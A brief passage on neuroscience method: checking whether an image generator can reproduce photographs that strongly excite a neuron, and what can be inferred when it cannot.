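The test with true features becomes a check on what a generator can produce. The experimenter would take a photograph that strongly excites the neuron and see whether the generator can reproduce it, as Wang and Ponce did with random photographs. If it can't, and the reproduction no longer excites the neuron, we can't infer anything about the neuron from the absence of that photograph's features in a synthesized image.
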